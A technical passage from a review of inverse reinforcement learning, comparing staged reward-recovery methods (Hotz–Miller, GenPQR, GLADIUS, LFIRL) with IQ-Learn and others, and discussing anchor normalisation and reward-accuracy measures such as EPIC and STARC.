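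The table also weakens the case against AIRL. Zeng et al. and Zhang et al. left AIRL out of their benchmark results because it performed poorly despite extensive tuning, but they used only one demonstration. With 200 demonstrations, AIRL did about as well on Humanoid as PPO did with the true reward. Its instability may therefore be partly due to a shortage of data.

GRACE needed few demonstrations on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. With eight expert trajectories per task, its reward function ranked every expert state above every negative one, and the resulting policies matched or beat GAIL policies trained with 2,000. Part of this efficiency comes from the language model's training data, which covers concepts such as doors and keys and may include the reward code for the public MuJoCo benchmarks. To reduce the effect of this prior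 exposure on BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues added three new tasks. On one of them, which involved opening a matching door, GRACE's policy succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 20% for GAIL and 79% for PPO with the true reward.

A reward can rank states correctly and still be hard to learn from. In a task with two doors, an agent trained on a correct reward got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model full expert trajectories and asked for a reward that rises steadily along them, which solved the problem. But such a reward may encode the expert's route as well as the goal. Because the function scores states alone, the terms that reward following the route generally aren't potential-based shaping, and they can change which policy is best. A person can find these terms in the code and delete them before using the reward elsewhere.

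## The case for recovering the policy first and the reward afterwards

Unlike ML-IRL and PIRO, staged methods do not alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. They first learn a policy by supervised learning, then compute a reward from it by solving one linear equation and doing a subtraction. Economists had the main idea by 1993, fifteen years before maximum-entropy IRL.

### Dynamic discrete choice

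In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who maintained a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. In each period Zurcher could keep an engine, whose upkeep rises with mileage, or pay a large fixed cost for a new one. Rust wanted to infer these costs from Zurcher's decisions, using what economists call a dynamic discrete choice model.

Rust attributed the variation in Zurcher's choices to random shocks to each option's reward, which Zurcher could see and Rust couldn't. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Kang uses this distribution to prove that the model is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. Leaving aside a constant that makes the shocks average zero, an option worth $Q(s,a)$ has a total below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))})$. The best option's total is below $x$ only if every option's is, so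 the probabilities multiply:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-V(s))}\big), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The best total is therefore another Gumbel variable, shifted to the soft value. A similar calculation shows that the choice probabilities are a softmax. For the taxi driver whose highway is worth 2 and whose side street is worth 1, the soft value is 2.31, which is 0.31 more than the value of the highway. In maximum-entropy IRL this extra value comes from the entropy bonus, while in Rust's model it comes from the days when a shock makes the side street the better choice.

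Rust's own algorithm has the costly double loop. Hotz and Miller removed the inner loop in 1993 by working backwards from the choice probabilities. Since $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, any two actions in the same state satisfy

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s).$$

If Zurcher keeps engines of a certain mileage 73% of the time and replaces them 27% of the time, the Q-value of keeping one is about 1 higher than the Q-value of replacing it. Counting his choices is enough to learn this difference, but the counts don't determine the overall level of the Q-values, which is one unknown number per state.

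### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists supply the missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Let $a_0$ be the anchor and $g(s)$ its reward. The soft Bellman equation for the anchor then becomes

$$V(s) = g(s) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a_0)}[V(s')].$$

$V$ is the only unknown in this equation, and the equation is linear in $V$, so it has exactly one solution. The soft Q-values and the reward follow directly from $V$. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that an anchor identifies the reward completely.

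Economists need a specific reward because they want to predict behaviour under new conditions, such as changed dynamics. They also often have a plausible anchor, such as the price of a new engine or the reward for buying nothing, which is arguably zero.

Hotz and Miller estimated the solution by simulating an agent that always takes the anchor action $a_0$ and adding up the terms $-\log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$ along the way. This avoids solving a decision problem, but the simulation requires the dynamics. Kang points out that errors in the estimated dynamics build up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and that the dynamics become much harder to estimate as the state gains dimensions.

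In the two-state world, the expert is rewarded for being in B. Suppose an analyst instead assumes that staying put, which seems a natural anchor, earns 0 in both states. The equation then gives $V(A) = 0.974 + 0.5\,V(A) = 1.948$ and $V(B) = 0.474 + 0.5\,V(B) = 0.948$. The reward for moving from A to B is $-0.474 + 1.948 - 0.5 \times 0.948 = 1$, and the same calculation gives −1 for moving back. The table compares this assumption with two others.

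| State | Action | If stay earns 0 | If the two actions average 0 | If stay earns its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A | move | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | move | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

All three rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, but only the third is the true reward. The first, whose correlation with the true reward is −0.71, suggests that the expert likes going to B, dislikes going back, and gets nothing from being in either place. The second is the log-policy reward plus a constant.

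Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. For the same reason, a wrong anchor can't be detected from the demonstrations, even though it makes the recovered reward wrong.

### GenPQR: a classifier and a regression

Geng and colleagues brought the anchor approach to neural networks in 2020 with DeepPQR, short for Deep Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises it. The new method, GenPQR, lets the user choose a set of weights $\mu(a \mid s)$ that sum to one in each state, and fix the weighted average reward:

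$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

Putting all the weight on one action makes it the anchor, and the anchor action can differ from state to state. Equal weights fix the average of the rewards across actions in each state. If the weights are the expert's action probabilities, $g(s)$ is the expert's average reward in that state, which the user may be able to estimate from other data.

GenPQR then takes three steps:

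1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithms of its probabilities, $\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Start with a function $Q^{\mu}$ that is zero everywhere. For each recorded transition $(s,a,s')$, compute the target $\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\,Q^{\mu}(s',a')$. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from $(s,a)$, make it the new $Q^{\mu}$, and repeat.
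3. Compute the reward as $r(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\,Q^{\mu}(s,a') + g(s)$.

$Q^{\mu}$ is the total of $\log \hat\pi - g$ that an agent would collect by taking action $a$ and then choosing by the weights $\mu$, which is different from the expert's soft Q-function. The steps work because every reward that fits the policy has the form $\log \pi(a \mid s) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ for some function $c$. Requiring the reward's $\mu$-weighted average over actions to equal $g(s)$ gives a linear equation for $c$, whose solution is $c(s) = -\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q^{\mu}(s,a)$. Substituting this into the reward gives the formula in step 3.

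Step 2 repeats a regression with the policy and normalisation fixed, so it doesn't alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. Step 2 also needs no model of the dynamics. The targets are linear in the next state's value, so the regression averages out the randomness in $s'$ and avoids IQ-Learn's one-sample bias.

DeepPQR learns the anchor action's soft Q-value using only the transitions in which the expert took that action, whereas GenPQR trains its regression on every transition. DeepPQR therefore has little data to learn from if the expert rarely takes the anchor. After learning the anchor's soft Q-value, it calculates those of the other actions from the log-probability differences and fits one more regression to get the reward.

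The tests compare the two methods in DeepPQR's simulated environment, which has five-dimensional continuous states, five actions and a discount of 0.9. Each recording is ten steps long. Transitions are deterministic except for resets at the boundary. Both methods use the same policy, estimated with AIRL, and the table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Recorded trajectories | Anchor's share of actions | DeepPQR: squared error | GenPQR: squared error | DeepPQR: correlation with true reward | GenPQR: correlation with true reward |
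|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is large when there are few examples of the anchor action and nearly disappears when there are many. Adding actions restores the advantage because the expert then takes the anchor less often. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, the expert took it only about 800 times, and DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

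Another test used 20 actions and two datasets, one with states and actions but no rewards, and the other with states and noisy outcomes but no actions. The first reveals the expert's policy and the second the average reward in each state. Together they provide a normalisation. With 5,000 outcome trajectories, GenPQR's squared error was 0.21 using this normalisation and 0.44 using an anchor, compared with 2.25 for DeepPQR. With only 100 outcome trajectories, this normalisation was no better than the anchor.

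In all of these tests the normalisation is correct, because the anchor does earn 0 and the outcomes do average to the reward. The results therefore show how accurately GenPQR estimates the rest of the reward once it has the missing numbers, but they can't show how well it does with a bad anchor.

### ERM-IRL: one objective for the policy and the anchor

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use the same anchor but fit everything at once. Their framework, ERM-IRL, learns a soft Q-function by minimising

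$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}\Big[-\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \mathbf{1}[a = a_0]\,\big(g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$. The first term is behavioural cloning, which determines the differences between Q-values. The second applies only when the expert took the anchor, and it penalises violations of the soft Bellman equation there. This sets the level of the Q-values in each state. With enough data both terms can reach their minimum together, so they don't compete. ERM-IRL is a close relative of IQ-Learn, with a known reward in place of IQ-Learn's preference for small ones.

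With random dynamics, the squared term has the same one-sample bias as IQ-Learn's. Kang and colleagues correct it with a second network $\zeta(s,a)$, trained to predict $V(s')$. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust $\zeta$ to reduce its squared error, $(V(s') - \zeta(s,a))^2$.
2. Adjust $Q$ to reduce the objective, using the one-sample squared error minus $\gamma^2 (V(s') - \zeta(s,a))^2$.

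The subtracted term estimates the variance that caused the bias. GLADIUS finally computes the reward as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$, so it never estimates the dynamics.

Kang and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, the squared slope of the training loss is at least a constant times the gap between the loss and its minimum. Training can therefore stall only at a global minimum. The result covers neural networks if they are wide enough and can represent the true Q-function. The networks in their bus experiments had two hidden layers of ten units each.

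Those experiments simulate Rust's problem. Upkeep costs 1 per unit of mileage, a new engine costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table gives the percentage error of the recovered reward, averaged over the expert's decisions. Rust's algorithm and ML-IRL had an advantage because they were given the true dynamics and were set up with a reward linear in mileage, which is the correct form.

| Expert trajectories | GLADIUS | Rust's algorithm | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
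|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 119% | 46% |

GLADIUS also benefited from an anchor, which in this problem is usually replacement, as Kang explains. GLADIUS put the replacement cost within 0.3% of 5 at every mileage. Rust's algorithm and ML-IRL had to estimate that cost, and with 1,000 trajectories their estimates were off by 0.7% and 0.9%, respectively. About 43% of the test decisions were replacements, so the anchor accounts for some of GLADIUS's lead.

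Interpreting IQ-Learn's errors takes similar care. A method that returned zero for every reward would have an error of exactly 100%, and IQ-Learn's penalty pulls rewards towards zero. Its error mostly reflects the lack of an anchor and is weak evidence of whether it ranked the expert's options correctly.

GLADIUS is less reliable where data are scarce. With 50 trajectories, it estimated the upkeep of a bus at mileage 10 as 13.7, while the true figure is 10 and Rust's algorithm gave 9.7. Data were scarce there because the expert had nearly always replaced the engine before that mileage. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is hard to see in the average error because common situations count most.

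The main advantage of recovering the policy first is that it can handle large states. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the bus's state without labeling them as such. With 1,000 trajectories, the error rose from 1.2% with two extra variables to 11.4% with 100. Rust's algorithm couldn't run on a state of that size.

They also predicted that behavioural cloning would imitate better than GLADIUS, because it doesn't have to satisfy a Bellman equation. The evidence for this is weak. On LunarLander with one demonstration, GLADIUS scored 107% of the expert's reward and cloning scored 103%. With 15 demonstrations, GLADIUS scored 106% and cloning 107%. The standard deviation between episodes was at least 10 points in every case.

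### LFIRL: staged recovery for continuous actions

A robot arm doesn't choose from a short list, so an ordinary classifier can't estimate its policy. GenPQR has a version that estimates a probability density over actions instead. Chen and colleagues' method LFIRL needs only the slope of that density. In learning to remove noise from actions, a diffusion policy learns which way to nudge an action to make it more typical of the expert. That direction is the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the action. The soft value doesn't depend on the action, so for a softmax expert

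$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

LFIRL runs each of these steps once, and freezes the result before moving on:

1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, or load an existing one.
2. Train a network $\hat Q$ whose slope matches the diffusion policy's near the expert's actions. A second term requires each expert action to score higher than slightly altered versions of it.
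3. Train a value network $\hat V$ by minimising the average of $e^z - z - 1$, where $z = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)$ and the actions come from a simple reference policy. The minimum is at the soft value, up to a constant, so no one has to integrate over all actions.
4. Train an offset $b(s)$ and add it to $\hat Q$, then fit the value network again.
5. Compute $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for each transition, clip extreme values, and train a reward network on the results.

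Step 4 is necessary because adding any function of the state to $\hat Q$ leaves its slope unchanged, so the slope cannot determine $b(s)$. This offset is the same missing number per state that an anchor supplies. LFIRL has no anchor. Instead, it chooses the offset that keeps the squared rewards small, with a further penalty on the offset itself, and requires the Q-values to be zero in absorbing states, where the task has ended.

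The condition on absorbing states is a real normalisation, but it applies only at the end of a task. Everywhere else LFIRL relies on a preference for small rewards, much as IQ-Learn does. The two-state world has no absorbing states, so if LFIRL used only the expert's data there and didn't penalise the offset, it would return the same reward as IQ-Learn with a very weak penalty. That reward has a correlation of 0.43 with the true one.

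When Chen and colleagues removed the offset, performance fell on all the tasks they tried, which were mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. This shows that some calibration is better than none, but not that the offset is the right one. The recovered rewards did, however, correlate well with the true ones.

Step 2 has weaknesses too. It requires each action the expert takes to beat its neighbours, but a softmax expert sometimes takes actions that aren't the best nearby. For those actions, the requirement conflicts with matching the slope. The proof that $\hat Q$ is correct up to an offset also applies only within one connected region of actions. If the expert sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right, we can't tell from the slopes near each group of actions which group is worth more.

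LFIRL also needs a second set of recordings besides the demonstrations, made by running the reference policy and used in steps 3 to 5. Training itself doesn't interact with the environment, but someone has to collect those recordings first.

Coherent Soft Imitation Learning (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) also starts from a cloned policy, then improves it by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the log-policy reward measured against a fixed prior policy, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the clone's probabilities and the prior's. This reward gives reinforcement learning a good starting point, but without a further normalisation it contains no more information about the expert's goals than the clone does.

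### When the first stage is wrong

A staged method never returns to the policy, so any mistake in it carries through to the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the resulting error. If the data cover states and actions as the weights $\mu$ would, the bound multiplies errors in the log-probabilities by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount of 0.9. If $\mu$ is an anchor action that the expert takes only 1% of the time, and coverage is otherwise ideal, the factor is 910. These are worst cases, but they show why a rare anchor is a bad choice.

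Logarithms also magnify errors in small probabilities. On a log scale, estimating 2% for an action the expert takes 1% of the time is as large an error as estimating 80% for one taken 40% of the time. This makes it hard to recover a reward from an expert who almost always does the same thing, even though such an expert is easy to imitate.

Suppose the classifier in the two-state world estimates that the expert stays in A with probability 0.35, when the true probability is 0.378. With the correct anchor, the recovered reward for moving out of A is then 0.19 instead of 0. At a discount of 0.99, the same proportional error would make it about 7.6.

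This error is less serious than it appears if the goal is to reproduce behaviour. When the regression is accurate, the recovered reward is still the logarithm of the estimated policy plus a shaping term, and most of the error is in the shaping term. An agent trained on the reward in the same environment stays in A with probability 0.35, so it is no worse than the clone. The error does matter for interpreting the reward or using it under new dynamics.

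GenPQR's experiments suggest that both stages matter. With 1,000 trajectories and five actions, a policy fitted by behavioural cloning gave a squared error of 0.37, while AIRL's slightly less accurate policy gave 0.63. Using boosted decision trees instead of a neural network for the regression raised the error to 1.07 with either policy. In the 20-action test with 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, supplying the true policy and true average rewards cut the error from 0.21 to 0.10, so estimating these accounted for more than half of the error.

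LFIRL shows the same dependence. When Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with one trained by flow matching, a related way of generating actions from noise, and kept the same number of training passes, the final rewards were generally worse. Halving or quartering the number of demonstrations also hurt the results. Methods that use a loop are vulnerable to such errors too, since a reward fitted to too few demonstrations will also be wrong. But a staged method lets the user check the policy on held-out demonstrations before computing a reward from it.

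The lack of a trustworthy anchor is the harder problem. In medicine, giving no treatment is a natural reference action, but its reward isn't zero for a patient who is getting sicker. GenPQR's weighted averages help if a hospital has outcome records for similar patients, even if those records omit which treatment each patient received. The outcomes must measure what the doctors cared about. They must also be on the right scale, because choices determine rewards only relative to the temperature. Suppose the two-state analyst knows that staying in A earns 0 but records the reward for staying in B as 2 instead of 1. The method then gives −1 for moving to B and 3 for moving back.

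If the expert's reward depends only on the state, imposing that restriction can sometimes replace the anchor, as in AIRL. In the two-state example, if the analyst requires both actions in a state to have the same reward, the fitted policy gives $c(B) - c(A) = 1$. This recovers the true reward up to a constant without any loop.

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still try several. Changing the normalisation means repeating the regression but not refitting the policy, so the analyst can easily see which conclusions depend on that choice. In the two-state world, every normalisation implies that the expert prefers going to B, but whether being in B is worth anything depends on the normalisation.

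## How closely recovered rewards match the true reward

To check a recovered reward, researchers need an expert whose reward they already know, usually a simulated agent trained on that reward. Even in the simplest case, where the dynamics are the same as in the demonstrations, the result depends heavily on how they measure accuracy. For example, the log-policy reward, which contains only the cloned policy, can look worthless on one measure and perfect on another.

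### What each measure misses

The most direct check is to sample some states and actions and compute the correlation between their true and recovered rewards. Pearson's coefficient is 1 if one reward is a rising straight-line function of the other. Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the two rewards agree on the order of the samples. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the recovered ones are 0, 1 and 100, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.87. Both coefficients ignore the reward's scale and any constant added to it, which don't affect how a softmax expert ranks policies in a task without a fixed end, but they count shaping as an error.

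A second check is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and measure how much true reward it earns. This check ignores shaping, so the log-policy reward passes. It also tests the training algorithm, and the GRACE experiments with two doors showed that an agent can get stuck even when its reward is correct.

Researchers can also check whether the reward is higher for good trajectories than for bad ones. This takes little compute and works on tasks where retraining is slow, but it's a coarse test. A reward that only reflects whether behaviour looks like the expert's can pass it without ranking two competent trajectories correctly.

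Two more recent measures compare rewards after removing the shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. Adding a shaping term to $r$ changes the expectation by the opposite amount, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Computing this distance doesn't require knowing the dynamics or training a policy.

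EPIC distance can also mislead because it ignores the environment's dynamics. In the two-state world, the distance between the true reward and the log-policy reward is 0 if the sample contains only possible transitions. If the sample pairs every state and action with both next states, the distance is 0.71, because the two rewards differ on impossible transitions such as staying in A and arriving in B.

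*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) builds the dynamics into the comparison. One version picks a fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random, and converts each reward to

$$c(r)(s,a) = r(s,a) - V^{\pi}_{r}(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi}_{r}(s')\big],$$

where $V^{\pi}_{r}$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$. Shaping adds the same $c(s)$ to the reward's value in a state, so it cancels here too. The next step divides each result by its overall size, and the last measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, which is roughly how much true reward someone could lose by trusting the other reward's ranking of policies.

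For the true reward in the two-state world, $c(r)$ is 0.25 for each action leading to B and −0.25 for each action leading to A. The log-policy reward gives exactly the same numbers.

| Measure | Log-policy reward's score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, step by step | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour of a retrained policy | same as the expert | same as the expert |
| EPIC distance, possible transitions only | 0 | 0 |
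| EPIC distance, all combinations | 0.71 | 0 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 0 |

A STARC distance of 0 is enough for comparing policies under the same dynamics, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward can be interpreted or used under different dynamics. Step-by-step correlation is more useful for those purposes, though a low value may only mean that the method chose a different reward that also fits the demonstrations.

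### The 0.99 correlation on Hopper

The best-known accuracy figure for an implicit method is IQ-Learn's Pearson correlation of 0.99 on Hopper. Garg and colleagues computed it from each episode's total reward rather than the reward at each step, which they state only in the appendix.

The correlation between recovered and true rewards can be much higher for episode totals than for individual steps. In the two-state world, the log-policy reward is 0.5 higher for an action that leads to B than for one that leads to A. Its total over an episode therefore depends on the number of arrivals in B, while the true total depends on the number of steps spent in B. Each arrival is followed by a step spent there, so the two numbers differ only because of the start and end of the episode. If the expert starts in either state with equal chance and acts for 100 steps, the totals have a correlation of 0.99,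 while the step-by-step correlation is zero.

Episode length can also raise the correlation between episode totals. Hopper earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends if it falls, so good episodes are long. Any recovered reward that is positive on most steps will have larger totals on those episodes. CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, is an extreme case because the true reward is 1 on every step. A constant reward of 1 would give a perfect correlation between totals, and the step-by-step correlation is undefined.

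Garg and colleagues report scores of 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong, presumably measured the same way. Half-Cheetah episodes normally all have the same length, so its score may be more informative. The comparison methods also did well, with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. GAIL's ideal discriminator ends up with no usable reward, so its high score is surprising and suggests that the test is lenient.

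The Hopper result still shows that IQ-Learn's reward can rank whole episodes almost as the true reward does, which is enough to pick the better of two recorded runs. It provides little evidence about whether the reward for a particular joint movement is right.

### Nine methods on six tasks

Chen and colleagues compared rewards step by step while testing LFIRL, their staged method. On three mazes and the kitchen, pen and Push-T (block-pushing) tasks, they computed the true reward and nine recovered rewards for the same states and actions. The table gives averages over the six tasks, along with the lowest and highest Pearson correlation on any one task. DIFO and DRAIL are relatives of GAIL that use diffusion models in the discriminator.

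| Method | Type | Average Pearson | Average Spearman | Pearson range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | staged | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67–0.84 |
| ML-IRL | explicit | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63–0.78 |
| DIFO | discriminator | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.83 |
| AIRL | explicit | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.44–0.77 |
| ValueDICE | implicit | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53–0.74 |
| DRAIL | discriminator | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.51–0.74 |
| CLARE | explicit, offline | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.24–0.72 |
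| IQ-Learn | implicit | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.34–0.65 |
| Offline ML-IRL | explicit, offline | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.42–0.53 |

IQ-Learn scored lower than AIRL on both correlation coefficients in all six tasks. ML-IRL also beat it on every task except the largest maze, where IQ-Learn had a Pearson correlation of 0.65 and ML-IRL 0.64. A straight-line fit to the recovered reward explains about 28% of the variance in the true reward at a correlation of 0.53, and 59% at 0.77.

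This is decent evidence against IQ-Learn's accuracy, but weaker evidence against implicit methods in general. ValueDICE, which also expresses the reward through a Q-function, came close to AIRL. Chen and colleagues ran it offline, and it beat both explicit methods that also learn from fixed recordings. Access to the environment seems to matter at least as much as having a separate reward model. ML-IRL's average Pearson correlation was 0.22 higher than its offline version's and 0.16 higher than IQ-Learn's.

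The number of demonstrations may also matter. The kitchen task had only 19, compared with 2,000 for each maze and 200 for each other task. Six of the nine methods, including LFIRL, had their lowest Pearson correlation in the kitchen.

The ranking comes from researchers testing their own method, LFIRL, which needed careful tuning. One setting, the margin, controls how much higher an expert action must score than slightly altered versions of it. In the smallest maze, halving the margin cut the success rate of a policy trained on LFIRL's reward from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut the rate to 61%. If the baselines received less tuning, they would look worse than they are. An independent replication would be more useful than more precise measurements.

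The choice of reference policy matters too. LFIRL models the expert's behaviour as a departure from this policy, which in the standard setup picks actions uniformly. Chen and colleagues also tried a Gaussian reference policy on three simulated robots. The retrained policy's score fell from 285 to 208 on Swimmer but rose from 3,414 to 3,868 on Hopper. They acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. The reference policy is another assumption about the expert that high correlations on familiar benchmarks can't verify.

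The results also show that policies trained on rewards with similar correlations to the true reward can have very different success rates. LFIRL's reward had a Pearson correlation with the true reward of 0.83 in the smallest maze and 0.84 in the largest, but policies trained on these rewards at the default settings succeeded 98% and 31% of the time, respectively. Training a policy on the true reward in the largest maze would help show whether the low success rate was due to the recovered reward or the training algorithm.

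On Push-T and the pen task, Chen and colleagues tested the learned rewards by classifying trajectories instead of retraining. They scored balanced sets of high-quality and low-quality trajectories with each reward and measured how often it classified them correctly. They conclude that LFIRL's reward captures meaningful differences in behaviour. Offline ML-IRL classified 66% of the pen trajectories correctly but only 43% of the Push-T ones, below the 50% expected by chance.

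Offline ML-IRL's reward had a step-by-step Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the true reward on Push-T, so it was far from random. However, it may include a constant added to every step. This would not affect the correlation, but if a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards, a positive constant would favour long trajectories, and an agent that fails may keep going longer than one that succeeds.

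Without a shaping-invariant distance such as STARC, it's hard to tell why any of these correlations fall short of 1. If the correlation were low but the STARC distance were near 0, the recovered reward would explain the behaviour but differ from the true reward, because more than one reward fits the same behaviour. A better normalisation would then be needed. If the STARC distance were large, the recovered reward would rank policies incorrectly, and the method would need more data or better training.

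### The dispute over the soft Bellman equation

Zhang and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's inaccuracy to its implicit reward not being strictly required to satisfy the Bellman equation. Kang and colleagues go further, arguing that a Q-function learned by matching occupancy measures may violate the equation, and that computing a reward from it is therefore invalid. Both groups have ties to rival methods, since four of the five people who wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper also developed ML-IRL, and Kang and colleagues developed GLADIUS.

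The objection can't be literally true, because the soft Bellman equation defines the implicit reward, $r_Q$, and so holds for that reward no matter how badly the Q-function was trained.

It can fail for the true reward $r$. If $V_Q$ is the soft value computed from $Q$, the size of the violation is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')] - Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - r_Q(s,a),$$

which is simply the error in the recovered reward. Saying that IQ-Learn's Q-function violates the Bellman equation for the true reward therefore restates the inaccuracy without explaining it. In the two-state world with a weak penalty, IQ-Learn gives a reward of −0.36 for staying in A, where the true reward is 0. The Bellman violation under the true reward is 0.36.

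The criticism is more reasonable as an objection to IQ-Learn's missing normalisation. Because the reward of its anchor action is known, GLADIUS can measure a Bellman violation during training and reduce it, while IQ-Learn has no known reward to compare with. The objection applies equally to ML-IRL with an unrestricted reward network.

Deriving the reward from a Q-function isn't the problem by itself. LFIRL and GLADIUS also do this, and LFIRL had the highest average correlations in the six-task comparison. On a small grid world, Garg and colleagues tested a version of IQ-Learn that stores its values in a table, and got rewards very similar to those from the original maximum-entropy method. This setup involved so little approximation that there was little to make the two methods' rewards differ.

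In larger problems, there are at least three possible sources of approximation error. One is the separate policy network that IQ-Learn needs for continuous actions, which all six of Chen and colleagues' tasks have. With this network, the program uses $V^{\pi}$, the value under the network's policy, instead of the soft value. $V^{\pi}$ is lower than the soft value by the KL divergence between the policy and the softmax of $Q$, as shown in IQ-Learn's derivation. If this gap averages 0.1 at the next state and $\gamma = 0.99$, the recovered reward is too high by 0.099.

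This error is partly detectable. If the policy network is exactly the softmax of $Q$, then $Q(s',a') - \log \pi(a' \mid s')$ equals the soft value for every action. We can check this by sampling several actions and measuring how much the difference varies. Wide variation means that the policy does not yet match the softmax of $Q$.

Sampling the next state adds a different error. Kang and colleagues' simulated bus costs 1 to keep running at mileage 1, and its mileage then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. With the exact Q-function and a discount of 0.95, the single-transition formula gives −1.69, −1.04, −0.71 and −0.56 for the four outcomes. Their average is the true reward of −1, but individual values can be far from it. This noise lowers the correlation between recovered and true rewards even if IQ-Learn's Q-function is exact. It probably doesn't explain the results on the six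 robotics and maze tasks, because an action in a physics simulator usually has one outcome.

The third source is a penalty applied to limited data. In IQ-Learn's offline objective, only the penalty sets the overall level of the Q-values in each state. A weak penalty has little effect on that level, so training may stop before it settles, and the penalty has no direct effect on states missing from the data. The practical online version also penalises rewards on the learner's own transitions, which changes the target reward. No published comparison separates these causes, so how much each contributes is still unclear.

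### How a small error in Q becomes a large error in the reward

Suppose every estimated Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. The soft value is then also within $\varepsilon$, because raising every Q-value in a state by $\varepsilon$ raises the soft value by exactly $\varepsilon$, and smaller changes raise it by less. The reward is the Q-value minus $\gamma$ times the next soft value, so in the worst case the two errors add up:

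$$|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)| \leq \varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon = (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards around 1 correspond to Q-values around 100, so a 1% error in the Q-values can make the recovered reward wrong by up to 1.99, almost twice the true reward. The error is this large only when the Q-value is too high for the current action and too low for every action in the next state, or the reverse.

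If every Q-value is too high by 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the recovered reward is too high by only $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. This error is constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation with the true reward. Errors in Q-values lower the correlation mainly when they change from one state to the next. Neural networks tend to make similar errors on similar inputs, and consecutive states are usually similar, so their errors should largely cancel.

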